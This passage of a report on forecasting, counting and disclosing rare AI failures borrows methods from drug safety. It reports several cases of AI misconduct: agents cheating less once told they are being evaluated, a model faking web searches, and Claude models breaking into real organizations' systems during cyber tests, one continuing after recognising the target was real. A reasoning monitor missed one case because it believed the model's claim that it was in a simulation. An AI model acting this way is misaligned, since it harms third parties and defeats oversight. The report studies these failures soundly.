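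A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used an environment built to tempt agents into cheating. When the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

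The result covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen propose. Forecasts from tests could therefore be too high for one model and too low for its successor, and developers can't correct both with a single adjustment factor.

### Past conversations as test inputs

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid much of the mismatch by drawing test inputs from past usage. OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies. After the new model's release, the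 same graders checked real conversations to measure the forecasts' accuracy.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it had revised the simulation after the release. The rate changed by at least half for 13 prohibited kinds of content. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, compared with seven for predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

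Overall, the simulations predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior no better than assuming they would match its predecessor's. The simulations had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, but many rates hardly changed. They are therefore most useful when a new model's rates differ substantially from the previous model's.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

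Real conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists these simulations among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

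Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original transcript and a copy of the code from that time. When a judge model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the imitating model didn't have the transcript and code, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

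Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts for OpenAI's models based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Neither source covers all use, and the private ChatGPT data left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through the API, where a severe failure might do the most damage.

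Drawing inputs from past usage makes them more representative, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The team's search for new kinds of misbehavior had a detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000, and a failure just below that threshold would still occur almost 30 times in a million uses.

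Developers could try to combine the two approaches by fitting Jones and colleagues' line to past conversations. Fitting it requires ten inputs with measurable elicitation probabilities, but a sample of ordinary conversations may contain none, even after hundreds of replies to each. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. They add that this would still miss failures that depend on a new ability or tool if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use it.

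## Finding unexpected failures in user and incident reports

Testers can count, estimate or forecast only failures they have thought to define, but users run into others. Someone whose AI agent deletes a folder of photographs may complain to the developer, post about it online or submit a report to a public database. Drug safety staff have long searched similar spontaneous reports for unexpected harms from medicines.

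Their main statistical tool is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. It needs no usage figures, so outsiders could apply it to AI models whose developers don't publish any. But the results are easy to misread, and drug researchers often do.

### Four measures from one table

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that the common measures all start from four counts. Suppose a public database of complaints about AI agents has 800 reports about one model version, version X, and 40,000 about all other versions. File deletion appears in 12 of the reports about version X and 60 of the others.

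| | File deletion | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | $a$ = 12 | $b$ = 788 | 800 |
| Other versions | $c$ = 60 | $d$ = 39,940 | 40,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of version X's reports that mention deletion by the same share for the other versions:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{12/800}{60/40{,}000} = 10.$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

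$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{12/788}{60/39{,}940} \approx 10.1.$$

The two are almost equal because deletion is a small part of the reports in both groups.

Two other measures compare the observed count, 12, with the count that version X would have if deletion were equally common in reports about every version. Deletion appears in 72 of all 40,800 reports, so the expected count is

$$E = \frac{800 \times 72}{40{,}800} \approx 1.41.$$

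The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected one, so it rises by one whenever that ratio doubles. In its plainest form it is $\log_2(12/1.41)$, or 3.1. Analysts often add half a report to both counts, which gives

$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{12+0.5}{1.41+0.5} \approx 2.7.$$

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also estimates the ratio of observed to expected reports, but adjusts it using the rest of the database.

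| Measure | Value for version X | Lower limit | Usual threshold for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 10 | 5.4 | above 1 |
| ROR | 10.1 | 5.4 | above 1 |
| IC | 2.7 | 1.8 | above 0 |
| EBGM | 6.3 | 3.8 | at least 2 |

Analysts take the lower limits from 95% intervals, except for the EBGM, where they use a 90% interval. They usually also require at least three reports. Another common rule requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Version X passes all of these tests, but the thresholds are conventions, and passing them provides little information about how often the version deletes files.

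### Why Bayesian methods shrink small counts

A large database has many combinations of product and event with an expected count close to zero. If 10,000 combinations each have an expected count of 0.01, about 100 of them will have at least one report by chance. Each of those will have an observed count at least 100 times its expected count.

Bayesian methods prevent most of these false alarms by starting from a prior, which treats very large ratios as unlikely until there is enough evidence for them. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, illustrate this with a simple prior whose average is 1, meaning no association. The estimated ratio then becomes

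$$\frac{a+0.5}{E+0.5}.$$

With one report where 0.01 were expected, the prior lowers the estimate from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or 2.9. It lowers version X's estimate only from 8.5 to 6.5. The prior matters less as reports accumulate. If version X had ten times as many deletion reports and ten times the expected count, its estimate would be 8.2.

The half report in the IC has the same effect. The EBGM usually has a more flexible prior, which mixes two distributions. One represents the many combinations with no real association, and the other represents the few that have one. Analysts fit this mixture to every combination in the database. If $\lambda$ is the true ratio of observed to expected reports, the measure is

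$$\text{EBGM} = e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln\lambda \,\mid\, a]}.$$

A single two-by-two table isn't enough to calculate a fitted EBGM, because the prior depends on all the other tables. The value of 6.3 for version X uses Tan and colleagues' simple prior.

But shrinkage can delay the discovery of a real harm that has produced only one or two reports, so when the failure is severe, people should read those reports whatever the ratio is.

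The choice of measure can change which products look suspicious. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, searched US drug reports for possible causes of diabetes insipidus, a rare disorder of the body's water balance. Of the 50 drugs with the most reports of it, 47 passed the ROR threshold, 40 the IC threshold and 32 the EBGM threshold. In Japan's smaller database, only eight of the same 50 drugs passed the ROR threshold, and three passed each of the other two. Lithium, a well-known cause, passed all three in Japan.

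### How the ratio can rise without more failures

Suppose the developer of version X fixes a formatting bug that had caused half of the complaints about that version. In the next period, the database receives 400 reports about version X instead of 800, and 12 of them again mention deletion. If nothing changes for the other versions, the PRR doubles from 10 to 20 and the IC rises from 2.7 to 3.4. Both measures rise even though the product improved and there is no evidence that deletions became more frequent.

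The odds ratio shows why this happens. Let $D$ be the number of deletion reports per task and $M$ the number of reports about other problems per task, with subscripts for version X and for the others. Then

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{D_X/D_O}{M_X/M_O}.$$

Suppose people ran 4 million tasks with version X and 20 million with the other versions, figures that only the developers know. Both groups then have three deletion reports per million tasks, but version X has 197 reports per million about other problems, while the other versions have 1,997. The ROR is 10.1 entirely because users report other problems less often with version X.

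Disproportionality measures therefore compare the mix of reported problems, not the rate of any one problem. This is a serious weakness for AI models in particular, because if each new model makes fewer ordinary mistakes than the last, the ratio for a severe failure will rise even if that failure stays equally common. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these measures to compare the safety of drugs, and the same advice would apply to models.

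If only one user in a hundred reports a problem of any kind, all the rates in the formula fall by the same factor and the ROR doesn't change. Underreporting distorts the ratio only when it affects one combination of version and problem differently from the rest.

### Publicity, missing reports, duplicates and masking

Publicity can inflate the ratio. If a widely shared story about version X deleting someone's thesis makes its users ten times as likely to report a deletion, the ratio can reach 10 even though the version deletes no more files than any other. Publicity can also increase reports about similar products. For example, after the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market, reports of severe muscle breakdown increased for related drugs.

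Analysts can check whether a ratio rose before or after the news coverage. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, a study of the diabetes and weight-loss drug, combines such a check with a comparison limited to similar drugs. Neither step fully removes the problem, because a news story may have led users to notice a real failure.

Some failures produce few reports, however severe they are. Users can't report a failure they haven't noticed, such as a deleted file or a subtle error in code that seems to work. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, warns that public reports over-represent sudden and alarming events. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event that someone could report.

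Duplicates cause the opposite error. If version X's 12 deletion reports were three incidents, each reported four times, the PRR would fall from 10 to 2.5 and its lower limit to 0.8, so there would no longer be a signal. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* removed 3.4 million of 21.6 million US drug records, or 16%, as duplicates. It kept one record per case number, which would miss duplicates when two people reported the same event under different numbers.

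A common problem can also hide a rare one, an effect that drug safety staff call masking. Suppose a login fault brings in another 7,200 reports about version X. Its 12 deletion reports are now 0.15% of its 8,000 reports, the same share as for other versions, so the PRR is 1. Masking can also come from the comparison group. Even without the login reports, the PRR would be 1 if a rival version often deleted files and 600 of the 40,000 reports about other versions mentioned deletion. Analysts who suspect masking can repeat the calculation without the login reports or the rival version's reports.

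Different products may also attract different users. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug can have many reports of pancreatitis without causing any. Similarly, if people choose version X to clean up their disks, it will have more deletion reports than a version they use to write poetry. A fairer comparison would include only reports about file management, if the reports record what the user was doing.

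Finally, searching every version for every kind of problem can raise many false alarms. With 50 versions and 200 kinds of problem, there are 10,000 combinations to test, and a 2.5% risk of a false alarm in each could produce up to 250. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug studies, most of which didn't adequately account for running many tests.

### What a signal permits

Drug safety staff call a ratio above the threshold a signal of disproportionate reporting. This statistical result becomes a safety signal only if further evidence suggests a new harm that the product may have caused. A high ratio justifies looking for that evidence, but it doesn't establish a cause, give a failure rate or rank products by risk. A low ratio doesn't show that a product is safe, because masking or missing reports may explain it.

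Drug safety staff next check whether the problem is already known and read the individual reports. For version X, reviewers would compare the 12 reports with the developer's system card, remove duplicates and judge whether the model caused each deletion. They would also look for features the reports share, such as a particular operating system or very long folder names.

Testers can use those shared features to choose which tasks to run. If deletions occur in three out of every million tasks, 10,000 ordinary runs have a 97% chance of containing none. But if most of the 12 reports mention folders on a network drive, testers can run both version X and an older version thousands of times on tasks with network drives. A developer can also search its logs for similar tasks that nobody reported.

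When doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, it seemed to affect patients in general. Researchers who later analyzed reports in the US vaccine database found that the added risk appeared to be limited to younger men, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that analyzing reports by age and sex from the start could have identified that group sooner.

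Waiting for proof before taking any action can be a mistake when the harm is severe. US health officials postponed RotaShield vaccinations on weak evidence of harm, and the harm was later confirmed. But weak evidence can also cause needless alarm, as happened with reports of pancreatitis in people taking drugs related to semaglutide.

### The READUS-PV guideline

Public access to drug reports has made disproportionality studies easy to produce, and many are poor. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes two reviews of published studies. More than 75% of studies left out details that readers need to understand or repeat the analysis, such as the comparison group or the threshold for a signal. More than 66% overinterpreted their results, for example by claiming that a drug caused a harm or giving unjustified medical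 advice.

In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on the READUS-PV guideline, which has 14 items for the full article and four more for the abstract. Under the guideline, authors should explain why the analysis is needed, how they defined cases and chose the comparison group, and whether anyone read the individual reports. They should also discuss the likely biases and say whether others can obtain the data and code.

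The guideline covers only how to report a study, so authors can follow every item and still choose a bad comparison group. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* argues that nobody has shown the guideline reduces false alarms. Most of the items would need little change for AI reports, but authors would also have to explain how they identified the model version and the software around it.

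### When the method suits AI models

A developer that keeps logs rarely needs a ratio of reports, because it can count the tasks on each version, search for deletion commands and calculate how often they removed something the user wanted to keep. For version X, this would have shown that the ratio was high because users made fewer complaints about other problems.

Reports are useful even to developers who have logs, because logs omit much of what happens after an interaction. A log may show that an agent deleted a folder but not that the folder held the only copy of someone's research. It may contain a chatbot's medical advice but not whether the user became ill after following it. Reports can reveal which events to look for, and developers can then use the logs to check how common those events are.

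Disproportionality analysis is more useful to outsiders, who usually have only reports. They would need a database in which each report includes the model version and classifies the failure using a common set of categories. The database would also need many reports of ordinary problems as a baseline for comparison. Drug databases meet these conditions reasonably well because they use standard medical terms and accept reports of both mild and severe reactions.

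Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI model failures. Searches of arXiv and PubMed found none, though companies may have run such analyses privately. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as "nascent" and says that studying incidents in aggregate requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

The closest existing data may be reports about medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 reports in a US Food and Drug Administration database to 823 devices that use AI, from 2010 to 2023. This averages just over one report per device, but most of the reports concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. An analyst who compared reports about any other device with the rest would mainly be comparing them with reports about those two.

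### What public incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. In October 2025 it had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). Editors group reports about the same event into one incident, so counting incidents instead of reports avoids many duplicates. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes this grouping as slow and sometimes inconsistent, and tests language models that suggest which incident a new report belongs to.

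Analysts who use the database have to decide whether to count incidents or reports. Abraham and colleagues found 565 reports about 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles, and 1,114 reports about 296 incidents with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. The vehicle incidents therefore had about twice as many reports each, on average. Counting each report as a separate failure would make vehicles look about twice as prominent, relative to deepfakes, as counting incidents would.

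The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses a machine learning model to find AI incidents in the news. It covers more stories but has more duplicates. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot responses that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matching US entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

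Neither collection is much like a drug safety database. Most entries come from news stories, and many concern how people used an AI system, not how a particular model failed. Dai and colleagues give the example of police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. Research based on these collections may also omit the product's identity. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* didn't record which company had built or deployed the system in each incident, so its data can't fill even the first row of a two-by-two table.

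### Separating harm from use and reporting

A rise in the number of reports can have several causes, as the two 2026 papers on incident monitoring emphasize. In symbols, the expected number of reports is

$$N = U \times h \times r,$$

where $U$ is the number of uses, $h$ is the number of harmful events per use and $r$ is the share of those events that someone reports. If reports double, the product may have become twice as dangerous or twice as popular, or the press may have become more interested.

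Abraham and colleagues tested how well the AI Incident Database reflects events on the road by comparing it with official reports from California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles must report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most four vehicle incidents in any month, while the official reports had as many as 22. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123.

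They also assigned each month to one of six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid growth to rare and well controlled. The phases based on news reports matched those based on official reports 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of only 0.062).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the incident database because the two sources cover different events. The database includes accidents outside California and accidents in Tesla cars that a human was supervising. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a count of news stories as a trend in safety.

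The number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat, but the number per million miles fell, though not significantly (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models can't determine the phase on their own, and propose that panels of experts judge it using the data and their knowledge of where companies operate.

Few kinds of AI failure have anything like official mileage data. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate both use and harm from published figures. They multiplied the estimated number of US chatbot users by OpenAI's figure for the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. They then applied OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded badly.

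| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The total number of harmful responses rose by about 1.7 times, but the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the risk per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, that classification had a probability of 58.6%. The probability that the trend was too unclear to classify was 31.6%, and the probability that both use and the risk per conversation were rising was 9.8%.

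The method is useful because it distinguishes a growing problem from a growing user base. But this result is not independent evidence that chatbots became safer. The number of harmful responses is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of bad responses OpenAI measured, so dividing it by the number of conversations gives that same share. OpenAI measured the share on conversations it described as challenging, so the estimate of 4 million is too high if models respond better in ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may also have performed quite differently.

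### Systems for collecting reports from users

Better data would have to come from a system designed to collect it. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences. An administrator looks for patterns in the reports over time and decides in advance which patterns would lead to action. They model the proposal mainly on the US vaccine reporting system, and they know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

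Users can find failures that a developer's tests miss. In April 2025, a ChatGPT update made the model excessively agreeable, a problem that OpenAI's own tests had not identified before release. Users posted examples in which the model endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later.

Social media worked as a reporting system in this case partly because the examples were funny, shocking and easy to reproduce. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues point out that those accounts led to no comparable public response. They acknowledge that the delusions were also a harder problem to fix, because many of the cases had begun before the update, so reversing it would not have been enough.

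A reporting system's powers depend on who runs it. A developer can combine reports with its logs and change the model directly, but it can also ignore results it dislikes. A government agency or charity can apply public or legal pressure, but it may have no information beyond the reports. A large customer has some of the advantages of both. For example, a hospital that collects doctors' complaints about note-taking software can warn its staff about a recurring error and press the supplier to fix it.

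*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert working group, argues for a government system for reporting incidents, mainly because regulators could learn about harms without having to list every possible one beforehand. Companies could also learn from failures in one another's products, and would have to file a report only when something went wrong. The report recommends requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from users. The US drug reporting system similarly requires reports from manufacturers and accepts voluntary ones from doctors and patients.

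The working group acknowledges that even mandatory reporting systems can have low compliance, and that somebody has to read the reports. It cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the US will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it expects the benefits to be larger.

One proposal is to begin an incident database with a narrow set of severe harms, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm the staff. This would make individual reports easier to investigate, but it could make rare failures harder to find, because disproportionality analysis requires a background of ordinary problems for comparison. A short form for minor complaints could provide that background without a full investigation of each one.

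The other suggestion is to exempt developers from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. An exemption would remove the reports that could reveal rare failures the testing missed.

The laws passed so far will not create a database that outsiders can analyze. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California's law nor a similar one in New York, which applies from 2027, requires the reports to be made public. In the European Union, reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them.

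## What an evaluation report should disclose

Most incident reports stay private, so outsiders judge a model mainly by what its developer publishes about testing, usually a system card with a page or more of percentages. Medical journals and drug regulators have detailed rules for reporting harms in a trial, but the guidance for AI developers is recent and incomplete.

### How drug trials report harms

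Leading medical journals expect reports of randomized trials to follow the CONSORT checklist. An extension on harms appeared in 2004. Its current version, CONSORT Harms 2022 (Daniela Junqueira and colleagues, *BMJ*), changes 13 items of the main checklist and adds three. The 2025 revision of the main checklist includes several items from the harms extension.

Authors who follow the guidance first explain how they defined and looked for harms, because asking every patient the same questions finds more harm than waiting for complaints. For each treatment group, they then give the number of patients, the number who had each type of event, and how severe or serious the events were. They also state how many patients left the trial because of a harm. If there were no harms, they must report that too.

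Withdrawals matter because they can hide harms. If 50 patients stop taking a drug because it makes them dizzy, and nobody follows them afterwards, any later falls will be missing from the results. The choice between counting patients and counting events also matters, since one patient may have three seizures.

The 2004 version listed bad reporting habits, several of which readers of system cards would recognize. Authors wrote that a drug was "generally well tolerated", combined events of every severity into one total, or listed only events that affected more than, for example, 3% of patients. A 3% cutoff would omit a single case of liver failure among 3,000 patients.

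ICH E3, a 1995 guideline on the full trial reports that companies send to regulators, requires a short case history for each death and every other serious adverse event. Each case history describes what happened and when, relevant test results, whether the patient stopped the drug, and what treatment followed. It also gives the opinions of both the investigator and the company on whether the drug caused the event, so a regulator can see where they disagree.

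These rules don't enforce themselves. Junqueira and colleagues wrote their update partly because researchers had applied the 2004 version inconsistently.

### What AI developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm that either happened or didn't. This was presumably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts out of 328, which does not give the number of harmful responses. None of the documents described how much failures clustered, which readers need to know to interpret a count.

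Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the newest document it covers is from May 2025, so current system cards may be better. Some testers already publish more, such as Gray Swan, which reports the number of attempts and successes in its attack competitions.

A percentage without counts is especially uninformative when failures are rare. A developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 0.0% after no failures in 200 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 1.5%, or after four failures in 10,000 runs, because 0.04% rounds down. The invented model B had five severe failures in 10,000 runs, and with one fewer, its published rate would also have been 0.0%.

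Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could check, so proposals to have outsiders "verify" or "audit" such claims are premature. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where methods are least settled, but a standard format is much easier to write for a failure that testers can define and count.

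### Recent advice on reporting

Three sets of advice came out in 2026, two from developers and one from a group of government institutes. They differ most in which tests they cover.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) deals most directly with harmful behavior. It counts the severity of the potential harm among the things a safety evaluation measures. It also acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, Anthropic means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

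OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers tests of what a model can do and of how well its safeguards resist attack, but explicitly excludes tests of whether a model tends to misbehave. It recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, the exact system (including its tools, surrounding software and safeguards), the budget, and how they checked that the result was valid. The list doesn't include confidence intervals or a breakdown of failures by severity.

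Two parts of OpenAI's advice would still improve reports of severe failures. Evaluators should state how many samples they lost because the model refused to take part, which is similar to reporting withdrawals from a trial. They should also explain how confirmed cheating changed the score. The evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours. With both figures, readers can judge how much the estimate depends on the review.

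The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science represents AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice*, from July, advises evaluators to use a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items, to check automatic grading against human judgment on a representative sample, and to record every change they make to a test. When severe failures are rare, a representative sample would contain almost none, so evaluators would also need to plant some to check the grading.

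The document mainly covers automated capability tests. It excludes tests of propensity, attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. A companion post, AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, sets the general aim of providing enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

An evaluator could therefore follow OpenAI's list or the network's document in full and still publish "0.0%" for a rare severe failure.

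### The July 2026 transcript review

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations, none of which had noticed.

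The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4, all against the same organization | 1 | 1 |
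| Harm | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Broke into a company's application |
| Response to signs that the target was real | Recognized it and continued | Concluded that it was in a simulation | Recognized it and stopped |

A capture-the-flag score records whether the model found the flag. A run that broke into a real company without finding the flag would get the same score as a run that gave up. Even a separate score for unauthorized access would have been easy to overlook, because six runs in 141,006 is 0.004%, which rounds to 0.0%.

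The case reports described the cause, the damage and the model's conduct, and each requires a different remedy. The open connection showed that test environments needed better checks. The affected organizations needed a warning so they could secure their systems. Opus 4.7's decision to continue needed to be addressed in training, because a model that recognizes a real company should stop whether or not the test is faulty.

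The case reports also show that the six failures weren't independent. Four came from one exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real website, and all six involved the same outside partner. The rate of 43 failures per million runs probably understates how often Claude fails when it can reach real systems. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be 0.6%.

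In September, Anthropic reported that its review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them while preparing material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. A later, much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A published failure rate based on such a monitor would have omitted the incident that worried the company most.

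### A minimum report

Kaur offers a 22-field template to fill in for each type of harm before citing a clean result as evidence of safety. It includes the unit of counting, the number of trials and failures, how similar the results were within groups of prompts, an exact upper confidence bound, and the method's success rate against a known unsafe model. The last steps are to state which claim the result supports and whether the harm may be too rare for any practical test.

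According to Kaur, developers already have the data for the template's fields. They do have the counts, but measuring the success rate against an acceptably safe model may take months of new work. The template also has no field for severity or case narratives, because Kaur designed it for tests in which nothing went wrong.

A shorter form could combine Kaur's main fields with the drug rules. The table shows this form filled in for the invented models A and B. Some further details are also invented, including that the prompts came from 400 templates and that results within a template had a correlation of 0.1.

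| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Model without the product's filters | Same |
| Definition of a severe failure | Attached, dated before the test | Same |
| Inputs | 400 templates, 25 versions of each | Same |
| Runs started | 10,038 | 10,042 |
| Runs excluded | 38, all software crashes | 42, all software crashes |
| Runs counted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs that the grader flagged as severe | 98 | 106 |
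| Severe failures confirmed by people | 0 | 5, from two templates |
| Mild failures | 200 | 95 |
| Planted failures that the grader caught | 180 of 200 | Same |
| 95% upper bound, severe failures per million | 300 | 1,051 |
| Same bound, allowing for similar prompts | About 610 | About 1,600 |
| Success rate against a known unsafe model | Not measured | Not measured |
| Case narratives | None | 5 |
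| Claim supported, at 95% confidence | Fewer than 1 severe failure in 1,400 runs on similar inputs | Severe failures occur, in fewer than 1 in 550 runs on similar inputs |

The claims in the last row are slightly weaker than the bounds above them because they also allow for failures that the grader missed. They cover only inputs similar to those tested, so a developer would need evidence that the templates resemble real use before extending the claims to it. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry because it lets readers see that nobody has checked whether the test can detect an unsafe model. Omitting the row would hide that.

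The form also helps readers assess the excluded runs. If testers had dropped 400 of A's runs instead of 38, readers would want to know whether the crashes tended to happen just as the agent did something destructive.

Each of B's five failures would then have its own narrative, which can be brief. One might read as follows:

> A user taking the blood thinner warfarin asked whether ibuprofen was safe for back pain. The model replied that a few days of it would be fine. The combination can cause serious internal bleeding, and both reviewers judged that a user who followed the advice could need hospital treatment. The model gave the same advice in 6 of 200 reruns. The product's filter for medical questions was switched off in this test. The outside reviewer and the developer agree that the model caused the failure.

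Unlike the count of five, this information would let a hospital see that the failure concerns it directly, and let a company that uses the model to write code see that the failure probably doesn't concern it.

### Stable averages and vivid cases

There is a good statistical argument for reporting averages, which can be estimated more precisely than rates of rare severe failures. Model A's overall failure rate of 2.0% is based on 200 failures, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Model B's severe failure rate is based on five, so its interval runs from about 160 to 1,170 per million, a sevenfold range. A developer that compares new versions every week can learn something from the average but almost nothing from a weekly count of severe failures. Averages also let a buyer compare 20 models in one chart.

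This is a reason to publish the average, but not to publish it alone. The count of severe failures is noisy, but it is the only direct information about them, and the interval shows how noisy the count is.

Another option is to prevent good results from offsetting severe failures. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. Each recommended action has to pass five sets of checks, including whether the evidence supports it, whether the model has the authority to propose it and what it would do to the plant. An action that fails any of them gets no score, however useful it would otherwise be, and the benchmark ranks only the remaining actions by usefulness. A report still has to give the number of failed actions beside the ranking, because a model could recommend 50 dangerous actions out of 1,000 and have an excellent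 average over the other 950.

Case narratives have the opposite weakness, because a frightening transcript affects readers in much the same way whether it came from a hundred runs or a hundred million. Whoever chooses the cases can also mislead readers by picking the most alarming or the most excusable ones. Publishing every confirmed severe failure along with the total number of runs largely solves both problems. If there are hundreds of cases, testers could describe the worst ones and a random sample of the rest, and label each group.

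Narratives can also be wrong about why an incident happened. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, largely because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and that their reasoning was biased toward that belief. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said.

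The internal research model had stopped by itself when it realized its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. But when researchers reran the model from different points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

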